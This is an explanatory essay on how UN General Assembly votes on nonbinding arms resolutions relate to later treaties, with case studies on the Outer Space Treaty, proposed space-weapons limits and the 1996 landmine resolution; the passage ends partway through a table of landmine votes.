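# What votes on nonbinding arms resolutions predict about later binding treaties

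## What does a General Assembly vote on weapons commit states to, and how can a treaty follow?

All 193 member states of the United Nations sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. *UN General Assembly First Committee*, an overview by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the votes, reports that the Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons from national armaments. The Assembly now adopts dozens of resolutions on arms every year. They are not legally binding, but many ask for a treaty, which would bind the states that join it. Some of those treaties have been concluded, while others with larger majorities behind them have not. The voting records are public and go back decades, so they may help predict which weapons states will agree to limit. How much they help depends on what a state commits to when it votes and on what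 has to happen between a vote and a treaty.

### The legal weight of a resolution

Voting for an arms resolution places no new legal obligation on a state. Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may consider the principles of disarmament and "may make recommendations" about them to member states and to the Security Council. If a government votes for a ban on a weapon and then orders more of it, the vote alone gives no other state a legal claim against it.

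Ramsden (2021) argues in *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability* that resolutions still serve as evidence of international law, although they are not a source of it. The evidence is strongest where the text lays down a rule, a large majority backs it and states' explanations of their votes point the same way. The International Court of Justice accepted in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that resolutions can sometimes provide such evidence. But it found that the Assembly's many resolutions against using nuclear weapons did not establish a legal ban, because substantial numbers of states had voted no or abstained.

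Many arms resolutions do not claim to state existing law, but urge governments to agree on rules later. Ramsden describes this kind of law-making as having two stages. States first declare the principles they can agree on in a resolution, then write them into a treaty. A 1946 resolution on genocide led to the Genocide Convention in this way, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights led to the later human rights covenants. Ramsden also mentions projects that took decades and others that states abandoned. The successes can be identified only in hindsight, because nobody knows at the time of the vote how a project will turn out.

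### From draft to resolution

In autumn 2025, a draft resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East followed the usual procedure. Its symbol was A/C.1/80/L.1, in which A stands for the Assembly, C.1 for the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and 80 for the Assembly's eightieth session. A state called the sponsor writes the draft, and the sponsor of an annual resolution often changes only a few words from the year before. According to the United Nations' procedural guide *Action Phase*, the sponsor collects co-sponsors and submits the draft, and the UN secretariat then translates it into six languages and circulates it. Every member state belongs to the First Committee, so the same states vote twice, first in the committee, which only recommends, and some weeks later in the plenary, the full Assembly, whose vote is final.

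A draft can pass without a vote if no state objects, but any state may ask for a recorded vote, which shows how each government voted. Israel and the United States asked for one on this draft. The committee approved it by 171 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the plenary discusses a committee's report only if at least a third of the members voting want to, so it rarely repeats the debate. The plenary adopted the text by 173 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, and the United Nations press service reported that Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against.

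A difference of two votes most likely reflects which states were present. Some gaps are bigger. In the voting table of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a 2018 decision on convening a conference about such a zone went from 103-3-71 in committee to 88-4-75 in plenary. A count is therefore easy to misread if it isn't labeled as committee or plenary.

States may also vote on single paragraphs, and the results can differ sharply from the vote on the whole resolution. In 2018 the plenary adopted a resolution on nuclear disarmament by 125-40-18, but the vote on one of its paragraphs was 167-2-6. That year the annual resolution on the illicit trade in small arms passed without a vote, even though two states had voted against two of its paragraphs. For a forecaster, the paragraph that mentions a treaty deserves more attention than the total vote, and the verb is the most important part of that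 paragraph. Wording that starts treaty negotiations is a negotiating mandate, but wording that urges states to negotiate, welcomes their discussions or asks for their views is not, however strong the support for it.

Unlike an ordinary recommendation, a mandate also binds the UN itself. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft Law* distinguishes resolutions that address states, which in principle do not bind them, from resolutions on an organisation's own operations, which bind the organisation automatically. When the Assembly decides to hold a conference on given dates, the conference takes place even if some states voted against it, though no state has to attend.

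### What each kind of vote can mean

Because a resolution is not binding, it is easy for a government to vote yes. A yes vote shows that the government approves of the text, or at least prefers to stand with those who do, but it is not a promise to sign anything later. Voting no is harder because it puts a government on what is often a very short list. A government that votes no may object to one clause, the proposed forum or the sponsor, and not to the idea of limiting the weapon. Governments may explain their votes before or after voting, and sometimes only the explanation makes the objection clear. Governments also use votes tactically. The United Nations guide includes among the reasons for forcing a vote showing how isolated another government is, or putting pressure on it over an entirely different issue.

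Abstentions are harder to interpret because they can reflect either opposition or indecision. Under the Assembly's rules an abstaining member counts as not voting, so abstentions can't block a resolution. Under the Charter, recommendations on international peace and security need a two-thirds majority, but only of the yes and no votes. The 2018 decision on the Middle East conference passed with 88 yes votes, fewer than half of the UN's members. A government that dislikes a resolution but knows it will pass can therefore abstain to avoid offending the sponsors or its own public, while staying free to keep the weapon. Other abstentions come from indecision. In *Signalling opposition or struggling to compromise?*, Weyrauch finds that coalition governments abstain more often as their parties drift further apart on foreign policy, and doubts the common scholarly practice of treating every abstention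 as a mild no.

A state that misses a vote may have no view on the resolution. Small missions cannot cover every meeting, and under Article 19 of the Charter a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote. But some governments stay away on purpose, typically when two powerful partners want opposite votes from them. Press reports commonly name the states that abstained and seldom mention those that were absent, so absence draws the least attention.

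Adoption without a vote means only that no state asked for one. About 80 percent of Assembly resolutions pass this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, which distinguishes such consensus from unanimity because governments with reservations can let a text through and state their reservations at the meeting. Any of them can later ask for a vote instead. The resolution on small arms passed without a vote from 2022 to 2025. In October 2026, a committee vote on it was 178-1-0, with only the United States against, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

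Arms are a more disputed subject than most. Of the 68 texts that the First Committee approved in 2018, 42 went to a recorded vote in whole or in part, according to *United Nations First Committee*, a history of the committee by NTI, a nuclear security organisation. Hug (2012) points out in *What's in a vote?* that most Assembly decisions leave no recorded vote, so the recorded ones are a selected sample that overrepresents disputed subjects. The decisions missing from that sample are also the hardest to classify. Reaching Critical Will regards consensus resolutions as a sign of subjects "ripe for negotiation", but the sponsors may equally have reached consensus by deleting whatever any state objected to, since a state that can break a consensus can demand concessions for joining it.

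### Four routes to a treaty

A treaty takes several further steps, and the effort can fail at any of them. A group of states must first have a mandate to negotiate, or give itself one. Talks then last for weeks or decades. If they succeed, the negotiators adopt a text, which settles the wording but doesn't yet bind anyone. Governments sign it to declare that they intend to join, then ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, to consent formally to its obligations. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and binds only those states, called its states parties. The text sets the number required, which was thirty for the Convention on Cluster Munitions and fifty for the Arms Trade Treaty.

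A state's power to block a treaty depends on where the talks take place. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including every state with nuclear weapons, and acts only by consensus. One member can therefore block a finished text, or prevent talks from starting by rejecting the programme of work. By 2010 the deadlock there had become a central subject of debate in the First Committee. NTI reports that states broadly agreed it should end, but that Pakistan, Cuba and Brazil were among those that defended the consensus rule and rejected any move to negotiate elsewhere.

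The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, is another forum with the same rule. Its members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did on blinding lasers in 1995, but only if no member objects. This holds even though a member that dislikes a protocol need not join it.

The Assembly can bypass both bodies by convening its own conference, which takes a majority vote in the plenary. If the conference's rules allow voting, a single state cannot block a text. The supporters of a nuclear weapons ban chose this route in 2016. But the Assembly sometimes requires its conferences to decide by consensus. It did so for the Arms Trade Treaty, and in 2013 three states objected to the final text. According to DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, some delegations argued that acceptance by an overwhelming majority counted as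 consensus, but the president of the conference ruled that it did not. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the plenary, which adopted it by a vote within a week. An objection at such a conference can therefore delay the majority by less than a week, whereas an objection in the Conference on Disarmament can block a text for decades.

Finally, willing states can negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines in 1997. They set their own rules and invite governments that share their aim. Opponents cannot veto the treaty, but they can stay away and press their allies to do the same.

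A forecast from votes depends on the forum chosen for negotiations, because two resolutions with identical votes can end differently for that reason alone. A state that has the weapon and wants to keep it can hold up a popular proposal for as long as the majority insists on a forum that requires consensus. If the majority moves to a forum without a veto, a treaty becomes much more likely, including one that this state never joins.

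### Three outcomes and a measure

A vote might predict that states will adopt a treaty, that the treaty will enter into force, or that it will bind the states whose weapons it concerns. A treaty can reach one of these stages without reaching the next. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was adopted in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only fifty ratifications, from any states, so it was able to enter into force in 2021 even though no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

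A capable state here is one that has the weapon or could soon build it, and whose restraint the treaty would need. For nuclear weapons, the group is small and well known. For landmines, which are cheap and simple, it includes dozens of states. For weapons that depend mainly on software, it is hard to say which states belong. Researchers should fix the list before they look at who joined the treaty, because they may otherwise be tempted to count as capable exactly those states that stayed out.

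The size of a majority also needs a measure. The yes share is the number of yes votes divided by all yes, no and abstaining votes; absent states do not count. Suppose that the plenary votes 120-10-40 on a treaty against an invented weapon, with 23 states absent:

yes share = 120 / (120 + 10 + 40) = 120 / 170 = 71 percent

The Assembly ignores abstentions when it calculates a majority, so the majority would be 120 out of 130, or 92 percent. That figure determines whether the resolution passes, but it leaves out the forty governments that abstained. The yes share, which includes abstentions in the total, depends on attendance. If twenty of the forty had stayed away instead of abstaining, it would have risen from 71 to 80 percent without any government changing its mind.

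Suppose further that eight states can build the weapon, and that one of them voted yes, four voted no and three abstained. The yes share among these states is one in eight. The overall count could still have been 120-10-40, with a yes share of 71 percent, if all eight had voted yes and other states had supplied the noes and abstentions. Real votes show the same gap between the overall count and how particular states voted. In November 2026 the First Committee approved a draft on regional control of conventional arms by 180-2-0, a yes share of 99 percent, as reported in The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Pakistan was one of the two states that put the draft forward, and India cast one of the two votes against it.

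## Why did the votes of 1963 lead to the Outer Space Treaty when later, equally large votes led to nothing?

In October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Just over three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature, which contained the same ban in nearly the same words. Since 1981 the Assembly has asked almost every year for wider limits on weapons in space, often with 98 or 99 percent in favor, but no further treaty has followed. The majorities are too similar to explain the difference. A better explanation is that in 1963 only two states could put a bomb in orbit, and they had agreed not to before the Assembly voted.

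### The understanding of October 1963

By the early 1960s both superpowers had rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead into orbit, but neither had a good reason to leave one there. An orbiting warhead passes over its target only at certain times. It is harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo, and a fault could bring it down almost anywhere along its path. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Mexico proposed a treaty banning such weapons from orbit at the Geneva disarmament talks in June 1963. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. On 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government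 was ready to agree with the United States on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. President John F. Kennedy called for such an agreement in his speech to the Assembly the next day.

On 8 October the Committee of Principals, a group of senior US officials responsible for arms control, discussed the "bombs in orbit" proposal. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the United States had suggested replacing "nuclear weapons" with "weapons of mass destruction", apparently because the Defense Department wanted to keep the option of putting nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replied that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not say so, it should stay out of the arrangement. The representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department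 saw "no reason to tie our hands on other weapons", and the ban never covered conventional weapons.

The officials also had to choose a form for the agreement. George Ball, the under secretary of state, reported that Kennedy did not want an executive agreement, a pact that a president concludes without the Senate's consent. Ball said a General Assembly resolution "would avoid Congressional problems". A resolution has no withdrawal clause, so the officials agreed that the United States would make an accompanying statement to serve as one. Kennedy and Gromyko met on 10 October and reached decisions on the proposal. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, made the statement on 16 October, and the Assembly passed the resolution by acclamation the next day.

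The UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), resolution 1884 (XVIII), welcomed the stated intention of the United States and the Soviet Union not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and called on all states to refrain from doing so.

### From two resolutions to a treaty

The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, a smaller UN body, was meanwhile negotiating general rules for space. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty, while the United States thought a resolution was enough for the time being. The Soviet government gave way, and on 13 December 1963 the Assembly adopted the Declaration of Legal Principles, numbered 1962 (XVIII), without a vote. Under its nine principles, all states may explore space, no state may claim territory there, governments are responsible for what their companies do there, and a state that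 launches an object is liable for the damage it causes. The US and Soviet delegates both told the UN that their governments would respect the principles, and the US delegate added that they reflected international law. According to Ramsden, such statements make a resolution good evidence of what the law is.

Nothing binding followed for more than two years. In May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on the Moon, which the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to reach, and other celestial bodies. Each government submitted a draft in June. The US draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, and negotiators agreed on most of the articles over the summer. The two governments then privately settled the remaining disputes over access to bases on the Moon, reports on space activities and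 the use of military equipment in exploration. On 19 December 1966, in resolution 2222 (XXI), the Assembly commended the finished text, again without a vote.

The ban on weapons in orbit became the first paragraph of Article IV, and its authors changed little except the verbs.

| Part of the ban | Resolution 1884 (1963) | Article IV of the treaty (1967) |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the wording | The Assembly calls on all states to refrain | States parties "undertake not to" |
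| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | "placing in orbit around the earth" | "place in orbit around the Earth" |
| The same weapons on the Moon and other celestial bodies | "installing such weapons" | "install such weapons" |
| The same weapons elsewhere in space | "stationing such weapons" | "station such weapons" |

The first row shows the legal difference between the resolution's request and the treaty's obligation. The negotiators dropped the resolution's separate request that states not encourage or take part in such activities. They added a second paragraph that reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and prohibits military bases and weapons tests there. Several other articles, including the ban on claiming territory and the rules on liability, came from the Declaration of Legal Principles.

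The treaty needed only five ratifications to enter into force, but three had to come from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It therefore could not take effect without binding the two superpowers, whose restraint it depended on. It entered into force on 10 October 1967, and China, India, France and Israel have since joined.

### What a forecaster could have learned in 1963

The order of events suggests that the October vote recorded an agreement that already existed. Kennedy and Gromyko had met a week earlier, and the resolution opens by welcoming their governments' stated intentions. Later in the same session, the UN General Assembly referred to these intentions in resolution 1908 (XVIII) as "recorded in its resolution 1884".

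The 1963 vote and the statements around it were good evidence that neither superpower planned to put bombs in orbit, but they included no agreement to make a treaty and were much weaker evidence that either would sign a binding promise. The White House had chosen a resolution partly to keep the matter away from Congress, and an observer who knew this could reasonably have predicted that no treaty would follow. Johnson's 1966 proposal had its own causes, above all the approach of the first Moon landings, and the ban on orbiting weapons entered the treaty because the Soviet Union wanted a wider text.

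The resolution probably still made the treaty easier. Negotiators could copy a sentence from it, and both governments had lived with the ban for three years without feeling a need for the weapon. Nobody can say how much this mattered, because there is no comparable case in which the superpowers reached the same understanding without an Assembly vote.

A forecaster could have learned almost nothing from the size of the majority. All three resolutions passed without a recorded vote, so the clearest success in this field cannot be scored by its share of yes votes, the measure that seems most natural. The first paragraph of resolution 1884 and the statements by Gromyko and Kennedy would have been more informative than any vote count.

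The agreement was also narrow. Article IV doesn't cover conventional weapons in orbit, missiles fired from the ground at satellites, or nuclear missiles that cross space on the way to a target. In November 1967, a month after the treaty entered into force, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be testing a system that would send a nuclear warhead into a partial orbit. The United States did not call this a violation, because the warhead would come down before it had circled the Earth once. Much of what the Assembly has asked for since 1981 concerns the weapons that Article IV leaves out.

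### The annual resolution since 1981

In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against stationing weapons of any kind in orbit, and Western states sponsored a rival resolution. The Assembly adopted a text from each side, with no votes against either. These grew into an annual resolution called "Prevention of an arms race in outer space", which non-aligned states sponsor. Egypt and Sri Lanka submitted it in 2025.

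In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in orbit. That December the United States cast the only vote against the annual resolution. Its position has changed several times since, as these plenary results from selected years show.

| Year | Plenary vote | Yes share | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
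| 1983 | 147-1-1 | 99 percent | no |
| 1987 | 154-1-0 | 99 percent | no |
| 2000 | 163-0-3 | 98 percent | abstained |
| 2005 | 180-2-0 | 99 percent | no |
| 2009 | 176-0-2 | 99 percent | abstained |
| 2014 | 178-0-2 | 99 percent | abstained |
| 2022 | without a vote | none | did not ask for a vote |
| 2024 | without a vote | none | did not ask for a vote |
| 2025 | 177-2-1 | 98 percent | no |

The yes share barely changed in these years, although the United States went from opposing the text to abstaining, then back to opposing it, and for a time let it through. One vote among 180 changes the share by little more than half a percentage point, whether it comes from the United States or a country with no satellites. The share fell noticeably in the mid-1990s, when around forty mostly Western states abstained for a few years, but the prospects of a treaty were no better before or after.

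There was no vote in 2022, according to a UN release reproduced by SpaceRef, or in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's list, just as there was none in 1963. The 1963 resolution passed without a vote after the two capable states had reached an agreement, whereas in 2022 and 2024 the capable states could all tolerate a text that required nothing new of them. In the 2025 version, as summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the Assembly called on states to "contribute actively" to the peaceful use of space. It also invited the Conference on Disarmament to set up a working group "as early as possible", which falls well short of giving it a mandate to negotiate.

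The United States nevertheless asked for a vote in 2025. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, the US delegate objected that the text mentioned a draft treaty by Russia and China, and complained that the sponsors had ignored US proposals to change the resolution. It passed 174-2-1 in committee and 177-2-1 in plenary, with Israel also voting no and Ukraine abstaining. A Russian and Chinese resolution on transparency in space, which had passed the committee without a vote in 2024, was also put to a vote in 2025. It passed 173-3-1 in plenary, with the United States, Israel and Ukraine against. Ukraine thus opposed the text from Russia and China but only abstained on the one from Egypt and Sri Lanka.

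### Why the Conference on Disarmament produced nothing

The annual resolution gives the Conference on Disarmament the main role in negotiating any treaty on space weapons, and a single member can stop the Conference from starting negotiations. In 1985 the Conference set up a committee on the subject, but the United States accepted it only on condition that it would examine the issues and not negotiate. The committee met every year until 1994 without producing a draft treaty.

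After that the members could not even agree to set up a committee. Several governments wanted the Conference to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear bombs. China would accept those talks only if the Conference also took up space weapons, and the United States, which was planning wider missile defences, refused to negotiate on space. The disagreement held up both subjects for years. China later softened its demand, and in 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work with negotiations on fissile material and discussions on space. Pakistan then prevented the programme from starting because a production ban would have preserved India's larger stocks, and this dispute over fissile material also stopped the discussions on space.

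The majority in the Assembly has not called its own conference on space weapons, and the main supporters of a treaty have shown little interest in one. China's delegate told the First Committee in 2024 that negotiations should start in the Conference on Disarmament, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. That preference makes sense if China mainly wants to limit American weapons. If the United States stayed away, a treaty adopted by majority would bind China and Russia but not their chief rival, and most of the other states in the majority have no space weapons to give up.

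### Two sets of proposals

China and Russia put a draft treaty to the Conference in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Its parties would promise not to place weapons in outer space or use or threaten force against objects there. Since 2014 Russia has sponsored an annual resolution called "No first placement of weapons in outer space". It urges an early start to work on the draft treaty and encourages states to consider a political promise not to be the first to put weapons in orbit. The plenary adopted it by 123-52-5 in December 2025, a yes share of 68 percent.

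The United States and its allies have proposed limits on conduct instead. In 2022 a US-led resolution called on states to commit not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which leave debris in orbit. The plenary passed it by 155-9-9. In 2024 the United States, Japan and Argentina sponsored a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in outer space, which passed by 159-5-6 in committee and 167-4-6 in plenary. Britain leads a third effort, on "responsible behaviours" in space, and the committee approved its 2024 resolution by 166-8-5.

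The most obvious states to count as capable of attacking satellites are the United States, Russia, China and India, each of which has destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. They voted as follows.

| Text and lead sponsor | Vote | Yes share | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of an arms race (Egypt and Sri Lanka), 2025 plenary | 177-2-1 | 98 percent | no | yes | yes | yes |
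| No first placement (Russia), 2025 plenary | 123-52-5 | 68 percent | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Destructive missile tests (United States), 2022 plenary | 155-9-9 | 90 percent | yes | no | no | abstained |
| Responsible behaviours (Britain), 2024 committee | 166-8-5 | 93 percent | yes | no | no | abstained |

The Western texts have far larger majorities than Russia's resolution on first placement, but only one of the four capable states voted for them, while three voted for the Russian text. Ranking the proposals by share of yes votes therefore gives a different order from ranking them by the number of capable states in favour. Neither ranking has been much use so far, because no proposal has led to a treaty. The second ranking also depends on which states count as capable. Britain and France could probably build such weapons too, and if they are included, three of the six capable states voted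 for each of the last three texts.

The sponsor's identity matters a great deal now, but it hardly mattered in 1963, because the two capable states, the United States and the Soviet Union, had accepted the content in advance. In the autumn of 2021, according to a United Nations report from that year, the First Committee approved Russia's no-first-placement text by 124 votes to 35, with 22 abstentions, and a second Russian text, on further measures against an arms race in space, by 126 to 9, with 46 abstentions. Two weeks later Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test, and in February 2022 it invaded Ukraine. By 2024 the votes against had risen to 52 on the first text (123-52-6) and 50 on the second (122-50-8).

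The yes votes hardly changed over those three years, and the yes share of the second text fell only from 70 to 68 percent. But the no votes on that text rose from nine to fifty, as nearly all the abstaining states switched to no. Russia told the committee in 2024 that it had based its drafts on those of earlier years and updated them for recent developments. Some governments may have disliked the updates, but most were more likely reacting to the sponsor. Switzerland came close to saying so in 2025, when its delegate said that Russia's anti-satellite weapons tests had strengthened Swiss reservations about the no-first-placement text, on which Switzerland again abstained.

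### Can anyone verify a ban on weapons in space?

In November 2025, France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, set out the main objection to the Russian and Chinese draft treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, the three governments argued that the draft does not define what counts as a weapon in outer space and contains no reliable way to check compliance. The French delegate also pointed to Russia's possible plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The United States repeated the objection about definition and verification in its own statement.

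The 2014 draft treaty defines a weapon in outer space roughly as an object made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects in space, on the ground or in the air. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on the object's purpose. A satellite that can approach another one to repair or refuel it can also disable it, and somebody watching from the ground may see no difference until the damage is done. New Zealand, which voted against both Russian texts, made this point about dual use in 2025.

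The critics have a stronger case on verification. The draft leaves the subject to a possible later protocol, so governments would have to join before they knew how anyone would detect violations. Inspecting satellites before launch would be one way to check, but it would mean opening military payloads to foreign inspectors, which no major space power has offered to do.

But poor verification did not stop the United States in 1967. The Outer Space Treaty allows visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies but gives nobody the right to inspect an object in orbit. US officials accepted this because they had little use for orbiting bombs and expected a few hidden Soviet ones to make little difference to the military balance. The United States has more use for conventional weapons in orbit. In 2025 it announced the Golden Dome, a missile defence project that is to include interceptors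 in space, and the draft treaty would prohibit them. A government that wants to build a weapon will demand more of a treaty against it. So the objection about verification can be sincere and well founded and still not be the main reason for the no vote.

The Russian and Chinese proposals are just as convenient for their sponsors. The draft would not stop a state from developing, testing or keeping ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which China and Russia both have. New Zealand objected to this gap and also thought that a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space implied "tacit approval" for states that did so later. Mexico partly shared this concern. It voted for the no-first-placement text but stated for the record that it did not accept any right to place weapons in space in response to another state.

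### The case for binding rules, and for voluntary ones

China argues that a binding treaty is the fundamental way to keep weapons out of space. Cuba, which has voted against the British text, complained in 2025 that voluntary norms dilute efforts to get a treaty and leave open the possibility of using force in space. The 2022 vote on missile tests gives this complaint some support. The resolution asked only for a political pledge, and 155 states voted for it, but by the end of 2023 fewer than forty had made the pledge. The United States was among them, but Russia, China and India were not. Most of the governments that voted yes had no such missiles and would have given up nothing by pledging, so the gap between votes and pledges is a fair measure of how little a yes vote commits a government to do.

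Britain replies that the search for a treaty has been stuck for decades. Its delegate told the committee in 2024 that the "responsible behaviours" approach covers threats from the ground as well as in orbit, and deals with what states can observe each other doing. Anyone with a good radar can see a missile strike on a satellite, for example, but not what the satellite is for. Britain also says that voluntary and binding rules can complement each other. The 2024 text encouraged states to consider how norms might contribute to later negotiations on legally binding agreements.

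Pakistan has taken a position between the two camps. It wants urgent negotiations on a treaty, but its delegate acknowledged in 2025 that voluntary measures have helped produce binding ones. Resolution 1884, which helped produce Article IV, is an example. Pakistan still abstained on the British text because, in its view, rules about conduct ignore the weapons that states are building, and without agreed criteria governments could call anyone they liked "irresponsible".

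The 2024 resolution on weapons of mass destruction is the closest in subject to the votes of 1963. The United States had said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. That April the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban in Article IV, and Russia vetoed the draft. The two governments then joined Argentina in taking the matter to the Assembly, where the yes share in plenary was 94 percent. The rule had already bound every major space power for decades, so a large vote for it couldn't predict a new treaty. The vote showed that the understanding between Washington and Moscow behind Article IV had weakened.

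Russia objected that the new text could appear "to legitimize the placement of any other weapons" and might set off a conventional arms race in space. It proposed amendments to widen the text. Nitze had seen no reason to close the same gap in 1963, and the Soviet Union had accepted it then.

### Talks since 2024

By 2023, rival sponsorship had produced two working groups at the UN, one on responsible behaviours and one on a binding treaty. In November 2024 the First Committee voted 168 to 2, with 9 abstentions, to replace both with a single group that would meet until 2028. Egypt and Brazil, speaking for the states behind the merger, argued that it would avoid duplication and save small delegations the expense of attending two sets of meetings. Russia and Nicaragua voted against the merger, and China abstained. The new group can recommend measures of either kind, but it works by consensus,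 so each camp keeps the veto it has in the Conference on Disarmament.

Experts have found some common ground. A group of government experts adopted by consensus a report on a possible binding agreement, which Switzerland welcomed in 2025. But Switzerland wanted negotiators to use the report as a source of ideas, not as the basis of a treaty, which suggests that even a sympathetic government thought much work remained.

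Both sides repeated familiar positions at the Assembly in autumn 2026. Russia and Belarus told the First Committee that they opposed placing any weapons in space, and criticised the Golden Dome, according to Vesti's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*. Later in October, Russia proposed that states take on legal obligations under both national and international law not to place weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). National laws would bypass the Conference on Disarmament, but parliaments could repeal them.

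A second year of UN talks on space security ended in Geneva in December with very little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which drew on reporting by Breaking Defense. Jessica West, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, said the opposing governments seemed to be living in two different worlds.

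## What did the ten abstentions on landmines in 1996 foretell?

Supporters of a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines negotiated it outside the consensus forums that have held up a treaty on space weapons. In December 1996 the General Assembly passed a resolution urging states to pursue a landmine ban, with no votes against and ten abstentions. Within a year, 122 governments had signed the treaty in Ottawa. Eight of the ten abstainers have never joined it, so abstaining was a strong sign that a state would stay out. But 17 states that voted yes have never joined either, including the United States, which had sponsored the resolution.

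### The resolution and its count

The UN General Assembly urged states in 1993 to stop exporting landmines, and in 1994 it made their eventual elimination a goal. The United States and 83 other states went further in their draft of the Assembly's *An international agreement to ban anti-personnel landmines* (1996), which urged governments to "pursue vigorously" a legally binding ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring the mines, and to finish negotiating as soon as possible. It named no forum and set no date, so it was not a negotiating mandate.

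The First Committee approved the draft on 13 November by 141 votes to 0, with 10 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 10 December as resolution 51/45 S, by 155-0-10, a yes share of 94 percent (UN General Assembly meeting record, 1996). Some later accounts give a slightly higher yes count, perhaps because Bangladesh and Belgium told the secretariat afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour. The same ten states abstained both times: Belarus, China, Cuba, North Korea, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea, Russia, Syria and Turkey.

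China's delegate reminded the committee that the 1994 landmine resolution had passed by consensus and had mentioned the need for alternatives to the mines. The sponsors lost that consensus when they asked for a treaty. A forecaster who looked only at the level of support would have seen a setback in 1996, even though the proposal had just become more serious. The size of the majority didn't set this resolution apart from others either. That same afternoon, the plenary voted 170-0-1 for a text on regional disarmament, which led to no comparable treaty.

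### What the abstainers said and what they did

Seven of the ten gave the First Committee their reasons, which appear in its records for 12 and 13 November (UN General Assembly, 1996). China, Pakistan and South Korea spoke on the first day. Israel, Syria and Turkey spoke after the vote on the second day, and Cuba spoke on both days.

| Abstainer | Main reason in 1996 | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|
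| China | Countries with long borders and few advanced weapons still need mines | no |
| Cuba | The text leaves out the right to self-defence | no |
| Israel | It needs mines along its borders until it has alternatives | no |
| Pakistan | A ban without "certain key countries" would be meaningless | no |
| South Korea | The security situation on the Korean peninsula | no |
| Syria | It had not signed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | no |
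| Turkey | The text ignores self-defence and the mines that terrorists hold | 2003 |
| Belarus | none | 2003 |
| North Korea | none | no |
| Russia | none | no |

Most of the reasons for abstaining concerned a border and an enemy, which change slowly. South Korea said it wanted all such mines gone eventually but could not give them up while the situation on the peninsula remained unchanged. Israel said much the same about its own borders. Neither situation has improved enough to change either government's position. Cuba told the committee in 1996 that it used mines only to protect its frontier, and its delegate still announced an abstention on the landmine resolution in 2023, according to a UN General Assembly record.

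Turkey's statement was more specific, but it was a poor guide to what Turkey did later. Its delegate said that Turkey would have voted yes if the text had dealt with self-defence and with terrorists' mines. The treaty dealt with neither, and Turkey joined anyway. Its relationship with Greece had changed. In 2001 the two governments agreed to join together, and in September 2003 they filed their papers to join on the same day, so neither gave up its mines while the other kept them. Belarus joined that month too. It had inherited several million mines from the Soviet Union, many of them dangerous to store, and it needed foreign help to destroy them. Nothing in the votes or speeches of 1996 pointed to either country's decision.

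### The yes voters that stayed out

The UN had 185 members in December 1996. This is how they divided in the plenary and what they had done about the treaty by December 2026. States that joined and later left count as having joined.

| Plenary vote in 1996 | States | Joined | Never joined | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 155 | 138 | 17 | 89 percent |
| Abstained | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 percent |
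| Absent | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75 percent |

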